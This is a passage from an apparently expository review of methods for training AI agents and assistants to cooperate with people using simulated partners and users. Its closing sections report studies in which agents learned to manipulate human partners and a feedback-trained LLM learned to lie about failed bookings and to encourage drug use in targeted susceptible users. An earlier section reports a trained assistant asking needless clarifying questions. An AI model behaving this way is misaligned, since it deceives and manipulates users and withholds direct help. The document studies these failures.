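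Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online for the human trial. Each person played with agents from every training method, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The FCP agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, agents from a population that had learned together, and agents trained with a clone. Participants also strongly preferred the FCP agents to all three.

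This is stronger evidence than a result with proxies, and it directly compares FCP with a best response to a human model. But the researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen, and they used half of the data for the training clone and half for the proxy. The FCP agent practised with 96 partners, while the other agent practised with one rough clone. The trial therefore shows that training with a varied pool can beat training with a clone made from very little data. It doesn't show how well a clone made from many more games would have done.

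An unfinished agent in the pool can stand in for someone who is slow or confused, because its behaviour is partly random. But all the partners were learning to earn the same points, so none would deliberately and consistently do something that earned fewer.

### Partners with their own preferences

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example of such a person. One of their kitchens accepts soups made from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to make onion soup, so the final agent did too. With a human partner who preferred tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions to the same pot and produced mixed soups worth nothing.

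Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives each simulated partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a, b) = Σ w_k φ_k(s, a, b)

Each φ_k records whether a certain event happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and the weight w_k sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train two agents together, one to maximise the private reward and the other to maximise the game's points.
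3. Select the partners whose event counts differ most, since many sets of weights produce nearly the same behaviour.
4. Train the final agent to earn the game's points with this pool.

A high weight on picking up plates would produce a partner like the plate-fetching cook. The final agent could then learn to leave the plates to such a partner and fetch onions itself.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any human policy that doesn't adapt, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This is a weak guarantee, because a private reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good. In practice, the pool covers a habit only if the random weights happen to produce it, and the designer's list of events limits what they can produce. If the list contains only events such as picking up food and serving soup, no choice of weights would make a partner insist on walking clockwise.

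The researchers tested the method with clones of human players, hand-written partners and real people, and it earned higher rewards than the earlier methods with all three. They had designed the hand-written partners to differ from those in the pool, and the gain was larger with these partners than with the clones. People also rated the agent the most helpful.

### Generating new partners

Even a pool of 96 partners misses some styles of play that fall between theirs. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fill these gaps with GAMMA, a model that generates new partners. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, which has two networks. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, that captures the player's style. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the current situation. Once both networks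 are trained, the decoder plays in a different style for each randomly drawn z, and the agent trains with these generated players.

The recorded games can come from simulated agents, people or both. If human data are scarce, Liang and colleagues train the model on simulated games first and then fine-tune it on human ones, updating either the whole model or only the decoder. A developer can use a few human recordings this way to make the pool of partners more humanlike, without relying on those recordings alone to train a clone.

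Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, group the styles into clusters and train one agent that receives its partner's cluster as an input. During play, the agent has to identify the cluster. It keeps a weight w_c for each one and updates the weights after every move by the partner:

w̃_c ∝ w_c × p(partner's move | c)^η

w_c ← (1 − α) w̃_c + α/K

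K is the number of clusters, and η sets how quickly the weights change. When η is 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line spreads a small share α of the weight equally across all clusters, in case the partner has changed strategy.

Suppose there are two clusters, and each move fits one of them four times as well as the other. After 20 moves that fit the first cluster, it would take 21 moves that fit the second for the second to become more probable under Bayes' rule alone. With α at 2 per cent, it would take only three. In simulations, Li and colleagues swapped the partner for a different one halfway through the game. A version of the agent without the second line failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

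In the human trial, 119 people each played a four-minute round with three agents in one of three kitchens, under time pressure and with two recipes. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed. The agent that identified clusters scored significantly higher than both a GAMMA agent and a plain best response to the pool (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 for the overall effect). Judging by the degrees of freedom, about 86 people remained in this analysis after the researchers excluded inactive participants. None of the agents had trained on human data.

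In simulated tests on the Forced Coordination kitchen, the method did worse than the plain best response, whichever pool it trained with. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the generated partners played badly there. When neither cook can deliver a soup alone, an agent learns little from a partner who does nothing useful.

### Varying the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues proposed training one agent in many different kitchens, where a routine that relies on one floor plan would be of little use. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that a single agent trained by self-play across automatically generated kitchens worked well with people it had never met. But when they also varied the partners, standard networks performed poorly.

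Zhang and colleagues first tested Jha and colleagues' method in a simpler task, where two players score by going to the same one of two goals. The agent handled new goal positions but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners and positions. Varying the environment had not stopped separate training runs from settling on different conventions.

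Their own method trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens, saves each at three stages of training, and then trains a new agent with all 18 versions as partners. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do accurately only if it anticipates what its partner will do. This encourages it to learn about partners as well as kitchens. Scores in simulated games were clearly lower without this prediction task.

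The resulting agent allows for a partner's lack of skill. In one example, it is holding an onion near two pots. The nearer pot needs two more onions and the other needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer pot because it can expect the partner to bring another. With a less trained partner, it walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself.

In the human trial, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher on average than the other five. It had never trained in these two kitchens, while four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. It also did best overall with human proxies across the five standard kitchens.

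More variety in the partners does not seem to explain this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Their own pool scored 0.30, about the same as FCP's 0.31. The most varied pool scored 0.43, but the agent trained with it did worse with people. The agents differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

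### Closing off parts of the game

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get some of the benefit of varied kitchens without building any. They subtract points from a simulated partner whenever the game comes close to a chosen state, such as a cook standing in a particular corridor. The partner then has to find another way to do the job, usually slower but still sensible. The agent still trains for the normal reward, half the time with these restricted partners and half the time with a copy of itself.

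Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless. The method therefore estimates how many points the partner loses by avoiding each state, ΔV, and gradually shifts towards states that cost less:

P(block state s̃) ∝ exp(−β ΔV(s̃))

β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the choice starts out almost uniform.

The researchers recruited 40 people, who each played one-minute games with seven types of agent in all five standard kitchens. They also tested the agents with human proxies. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in every kitchen, both with people and with proxies. For six of the seven agent types, the researchers also calculated the average number of deliveries in the games with people.

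| Agent | Deliveries per one-minute game |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.2 |
| FCP | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 |
| MEP (a pool trained to act unpredictably) | 2.1 |
| E3T (a copy of the agent that sometimes acts at random) | 2.6 |
| State blocking | 2.9 |

The second-best result, E3T's, is the most surprising because E3T has no pool. Its training partner is a copy of the agent that acts at random 30 per cent of the time, and the agent learns to predict the partner's next move. Kang and colleagues built both features into their method, so blocking may account for only the 0.3-delivery gap between the two methods. The gap was much wider in games between separately trained programs. In Coordination Ring, for example, two E3T agents from different runs scored 98 points, compared with 316 for two state-blocking agents. Perhaps people adapted to the E3T agent in ways that another program could not.

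The trial may also favour the new method, because Kang and colleagues chose the penalty strength and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen. FCP did little better than self-play here, although it had clearly beaten self-play in Strouse and colleagues' trial. The two groups used different networks, pool sizes and amounts of training, so the low score may reflect this version of FCP rather than the idea behind it.

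### What the trials compared

The table lists five human trials of agents trained without human recordings. The agent in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, which switches between learned skills, also trained with a pool of self-play partners at different stages of training.

| Method | People | Kitchens in the human trial | Also tested with human proxies | Trial included an agent trained with a clone |
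|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 114 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Clusters of styles | 119 | 3 | No | No |
| Switching between skills | 24 | 5 | Yes | No |
| State blocking | 40 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Varied partners and kitchens | 73 | 2 | Yes | No |

The four later trials compare ways of building a pool of partners. They can't show whether using human data would have worked better, because none of their agents had learned from people. Only the FCP trial tests this, with the small clone described above.

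The skill-switching study also gives some idea of how far proxies can be trusted. Its agent beat HiPT, a similar method, in all five kitchens with both the proxy and people, so testing with the proxy identified the better agent each time. The proxy scores were a poor guide to which kitchens would suit the agent best, since it scored highest in Cramped Room with the proxy and in Asymmetric Advantages with people. The paper reports gains over HiPT of 22 to 47 per cent with people, but the average rewards it lists give gains of 30 to 75 per cent.

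### Human data in the Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi challenge compares agents trained with and without human data, but the test partners are proxies for human players. The games used to build those proxies are unreleased, so developers cannot use them for behaviour cloning and have to find methods that work with little data.

The strongest agent trained without human data used *off-belief learning*, which prevents the private codes that self-play agents develop. It does this by having the agent interpret its partner's earlier moves as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had chosen them. A hint then means only what it reveals about the cards, which a stranger can also understand.

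With two players, this agent beat the best response to the small clone, much as the FCP agent did in its human trial. Only the best response to a clone of the full dataset scored higher, and it had an advantage because the proxies came from the same games as its clone.

### Generic errors and particular habits

Whether simulated partners can replace human recordings depends largely on the kind of errors people make. Any half-competent player makes generic errors, such as moving slowly, forgetting a pot or hesitating in a doorway, so partly trained or partly random agents make them too. Particular habits come from outside the game, such as a convention learned on a website or a personal dislike of onions. A simulated partner reproduces these only if the designer thought of them or the random draws happened to include them.

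If a person alternates between A and B in the A/B/C game, an agent trained with the pool of five partners will have seen each move ten times after 20 rounds. It mistakes the person for the untrained partner, predicts A half the time, and averages 5 points a round whether it plays A or C. A clone that receives the person's last move as an input would learn the pattern from a short recording. The best response to that clone matches the person every time and averages 8 points a round.

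Before choosing a method, a developer can check for such habits by comparing how well two models predict a person's next move in a few recorded games that neither has trained on. The first model uses the moves so far to find the most similar simulated partners and bases its prediction on them. The second is a clone trained on other people's games. The developer leaves out steps in which the person simply waits. If the two predict about equally well, the pool probably covers most of what people do. If the clone predicts clearly better, people have habits that the pool lacks, and the developer can add the clone to the pool or continue training a generative model on the human games.

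## Assistants that must infer what the user wants

Best-response training needs a score. In the games discussed so far, the developer knew how to calculate it, but an assistant's developer often doesn't. For example, someone who asks for help with a letter may be the only person who knows what a good letter would look like, and may not explain it well.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an *assistance game* as one in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal, θ, which only the person knows at the start. The person's policy, π_H(a | s, θ), depends on the situation and the goal. The assistant's policy depends on the situation and on what both players have done so far. A best response is still the policy with the highest expected total reward, but the average now also covers all the goals the person might have.

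The assistant's evidence about the goal is the person's behaviour, which it can interpret with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions so far) ∝ P(θ) × Π π_H(action | situation, θ)

The assistant therefore uses the human model not only to predict the person's next action, as before, but also to infer their goal from their past actions. If the model misrepresents the errors people make, the assistant may help with the wrong task.

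Suppose the assistant is watching the cook who fetches a plate nine times out of ten, and initially considers it equally likely that the cook wants points or just enjoys carrying plates. It expects a cook who enjoys carrying plates to fetch one 90 per cent of the time. If it expects a cook who wants points to add an onion 90 per cent of the time, then nine plates and one onion make enjoyment about 43 million times more likely than wanting points. If its model includes the habit, it expects both kinds of cook to fetch a plate 90 per cent of the time, and the same ten actions leave the odds even.

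### Goals or errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is a general one. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which represents the goal, and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into behaviour, errors included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). If a cook always fetches a plate, all of these explanations fit:

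| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| Points | Tries to score, but has a habit of fetching plates |
| To carry plates | Always does what they want |
| To avoid carrying plates | Always does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |

Any goal would produce the observed behaviour if paired with the right planner, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. More recordings would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

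Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. In the simplest pair that fits, applying the planner to the goal produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need only be slightly longer than the program for the pair. A few more lines turn that longer program into "the person wants to do exactly what they do" or "the person follows a fixed routine", so these empty explanations are always close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the true explanation is never much simpler than its exact opposite.

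The true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate more than it changes what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but do not prove it. Their proof about the simple pairs assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

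Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond both what they observe and a preference for simplicity. A developer can build in assumptions of this kind, such as Boltzmann rationality, which treats errors as random. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite methods that infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. A bias that the developer left out could still look like a preference.

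Evidence other than behaviour can also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The steps of her reasoning would differ, though the call is the same. To use those steps as evidence, an observer would have to know what each one represents in her brain, which is itself a hard problem.

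A more practical way to get evidence is to give people a goal and record how they pursue it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can see which errors people make. This method also assumes that participants really adopt the goal and that they make similar errors when pursuing their own goals.

### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues took this approach in a simplified version of the building game *Minecraft*. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house that the assistant cannot see. Both can move around an 11 by 10 by 10 grid and place or break blocks. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 point for each incorrect one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but houses have regular features such as walls and roofs, so an assistant can often guess what comes next.

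The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues had used in the kitchen game. The assistant built almost none of the house. A block placed with 40 per cent confidence loses 0.2 points on average (0.4 − 0.6), and an untrained assistant is usually less confident than that. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that the assistant learned early that building tends to lose points, and stopped building before it had learned to predict the house. The shared reward also depended on the partner's actions, which made it harder to tell whether the assistant's actions had helped. After several changes, the best version built 7 per cent of the house.

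Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. One network has four outputs:

- the probability of each action the assistant might take
- the total reward it expects from the current position
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
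- the probability of each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the assistant searches through possible continuations. At each step it tries an action of its own, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

R̂ = Σ P(θ | history) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's. Training then adjusts the network to match the results of the search, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the partner's actual moves. When its partner was a clone, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the partner placed or broke from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

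#### Choosing the human model

The data for the human models came from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. They worked alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the blueprint. The table below shows four of the eight models the researchers compared. The prediction loss is for people building alone, and the last two columns show how much of the house each model completed by itself.

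| Human model | Prediction loss | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two models trained only on reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The behaviour-cloned model predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding piKL search brought its speed close to people's and made its predictions only slightly less accurate.

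Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. The most accurate predictor was therefore not the best training partner. Hu and colleagues had supposed the same when they improved their Hanabi clone before training with it.

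#### Comparison with imitation

An assistant can imitate either the people who do a task or the people who help with it, and the researchers tried both. To imitate the people doing the task, they had a clone build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the record, and trained a network to predict the clone's actions. At a low temperature, this network acts only when it can predict the builder's next action with fairly high confidence, much like code-completion software. They then trained the same network further to imitate the experienced human helper, choosing the best of 540 combinations of training settings.

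They tested all the assistants with the piKL human model.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The builders knew the blueprint and the imitator did not, so the imitator's training data had the same information gap as the game with four doors. The human helper did not know the blueprint either, but the data included only nine sessions of helping. AssistanceZero relied far less on the helper's skill, because it could practise in the simulator for as long as the researchers liked. The test also used the same human model that AssistanceZero had trained with.

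A trial with 16 people removed that last advantage. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the helper's imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

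Unlike the trials by Carroll and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, this one included an imitator. Participants found the planning assistant clearly more helpful than the imitator, although training the imitator on many more helping sessions might have narrowed the gap. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

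### Conversations that look ahead

Users often correct an assistant only after it has written a long answer to the wrong question. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and a correct answer scores 1 point. Answering at once scores 0.5 points on average. If asking a clarifying question raises the chance of a correct answer to 90 per cent, and we subtract 0.1 points for the user's time, asking scores 0.8 on average. But a reward based only on the assistant's next message would give the question zero points, because it contains no answer.

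Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a language model with a reward that covers later turns. For each possible message, a *user simulator*, a second language model playing the user, continues the conversation for a few turns. The simulator knows the user's goal, g, and the assistant does not. The message's reward is then an average over several simulated continuations:

reward of a message = average of R*(conversation so far + message + continuation | g)

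R* adds a score for the finished task to another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, and GPT-4o-mini played the user. The trained versions were compared with the original model and with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions. The table shows the trained version that did best overall.

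| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity rating, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5 per cent over the better comparison, or between 1.8 and 4 points on these scales. Interactivity improved far more, but the training reward included a similar rating of interactivity.

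In the document task, rewards that looked one to three turns ahead worked better than rewards for the immediate message, and two turns gave a good balance between performance and cost. In the coding task, one user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, with extra steps the user hadn't requested. The trained model asked which method to use and how to handle errors. The first response scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the second scored much higher on the look-ahead reward.

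On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent for the original model. But training also made it ask when it didn't need to. It failed to answer directly in 28 per cent of unambiguous cases, up from about 10 per cent.

In the human evaluation, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Wu and colleagues report that the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and that people finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original model. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one person complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". Someone also complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

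The trial shows that people can benefit from an assistant trained with a simulated user. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the assistant planning ahead, because nobody in the trial used an assistant trained only on immediate rewards. The trial also didn't include one trained to imitate good human collaborators.

### How realistic simulated users are

Most user simulators are assistants instructed to act like a user, and they keep some habits from their original training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that they tend to be cooperative and well organised, which makes the assistant being tested look better than it is. It instead trains a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. When UserLM-8b played the user in coding and maths conversations, it gave a more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o would do as the assistant.

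Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people, using the same customer-service agent and 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously, and the overall score GPT-5.1 gave was too high by 18 per cent of the rating scale.

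The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index that averages six measures of similarity to people, covering behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' messages, scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, so that training did not guarantee realism in a different kind of task. The human participants were playing customers from written instructions, and real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators.

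A simulator can be unrealistic and still be a useful training partner, as the weak Hanabi clone was. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore measured how much people liked assistants trained with different simulators. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulator. One type of simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user's side of real conversations, which makes it a clone of the users.

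In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the clone won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the role-player's assistant. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points.

With language models as judges, Suh and colleagues could test more training variations on a benchmark of real users' requests. An assistant trained with a basic role-player beat the original assistant 55.4 per cent of the time. Giving the role-player various personalities, such as impatience, raised this to 61.3 per cent, while training with the clone instead gave 68.4 per cent. A clone built from a larger language model gave 75.0 per cent, but a larger role-player produced little improvement. The clone's advantage was greatest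 in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding, where the answer depends less on what the user wants.

Carroll and colleagues faced much the same choice in the kitchen, between an assumed partner and one learned from human data, and there too the learned partner produced the better agent. Training with a role-player does not always fail, though, since Wu and colleagues used one and still found gains with people. Their tasks, rewards and assistant all differed from those of Suh and colleagues, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which of these mattered. One check that takes little work is to test an assistant with simulators it did not train with. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-players did much worse when the clone played the user, while the assistant trained with the clone also did well with role-players.

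### Raising the score by changing the person

A more accurate simulator reduces the risk that the assistant will exploit the simulator's errors, but it doesn't stop the assistant from exploiting the person's own errors, and may make this easier. Training favours any action that gets the person to behave in ways that increase the reward. If the simulator accurately predicts how people respond to pressure or flattery, tactics that work in the simulator will also work on people.

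In the kitchen example, the best response to the plate-fetching cook earns 6.6 points as long as the habit lasts. Suppose the agent can hide the plates, and the cook then adds an onion 80 per cent of the time. By fetching a plate itself, the agent now earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points. The cook might be grateful if they want points, but they are worse off if they enjoy carrying plates, and the agent may not be able to tell which is true from their behaviour alone.

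Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a kitchen game to influence their partners, using only recorded games between people and no simulator. In one kitchen, soup was worth double if the human delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away, and in one game the person dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this tactic, but people had left plates on counters and had picked up plates that were nearby. Offline reinforcement learning combined these two behaviours.

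In a second experiment, tomato soup was worth double. The agent estimated its human partner's current strategy from recent moves and blocked the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes instead. When the researchers paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same. This suggests that this agent's advantage with people came from changing the people's behaviour.

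In trials with ten people, agents that learned to influence them scored higher than clones did. Hong and colleagues call this influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows about the tomato bonus can coach people, but one that is wrong about what people want will steer them towards the wrong result.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why an agent might override someone's choices even if its reward is meant to represent that person's goal. If the person makes mistakes, the agent can score more by taking control than by leaving them alone. Uncertainty about the goal can have the same effect. Suppose a person left alone would achieve 10 points by their real goal. The agent could manipulate them into behaviour worth 9.5 points by that goal, but worth 100 by another goal that the agent thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being the real one. Manipulation then has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.5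 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, so the agent prefers it. The person's right to decide for themselves doesn't count in this calculation unless the developer includes it in the reward.

### Training on the user's approval

Some developers avoid inferring the goal by rewarding the assistant when users approve of its answers, but an assistant can win approval without helping. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on positive and negative feedback.

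In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of answers that encouraged it, so the assistant learned to give those answers.

Few real users would reward such answers, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2 per cent were, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

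Being rare does little to protect susceptible users. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and encouragement gains 1 point of approval from each of them but loses 1 point from each of the others. Encouraging everybody changes average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the susceptible users changes it by +0.02. The targeted policy raises the average however small the group is, as long as the assistant can identify its members. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them.

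The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference to the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training.

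All the users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four task types unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so with real users.

An assistance game removes part of the problem, because the reward depends on the user's goal and not on whether the user is pleased. In the building game, the assistant gets no reward for persuading someone that a wall is finished if the wall doesn't match the blueprint. But the developer must know the goal during training to calculate the reward. Small changes to the reward can also bring the problem back. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself, they warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place more.

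### What imitation avoids

Cloning doesn't reward a model for how the user reacts, so training doesn't push the model to find ways to change that reaction. Training would not have encouraged a clone of the recorded cooks to develop the plate tactic, and a clone of honest booking agents would usually report the error.

But people also manipulate one another, and a clone copies this too. If salespeople in the record put more pressure on hesitant customers, the clone learns to do the same, even though it gets no reward for making a sale. Language models learn from text that includes flattery and propaganda. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how much of language models' tendency to agree with users comes from such text and how much from later training on feedback. In their political conversations, the assistant often agreed with users even before the new training, which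 made it agree more.

Imitation is also much less protective if the developer selects the examples to copy by how much users liked them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour with a variant of expert iteration, which has a model generate answers and then trains it to imitate the best-rated ones. Each round is a form of filtered cloning, so if users approve of false booking confirmations, these pass the filter and the next version of the model learns to produce more of them.
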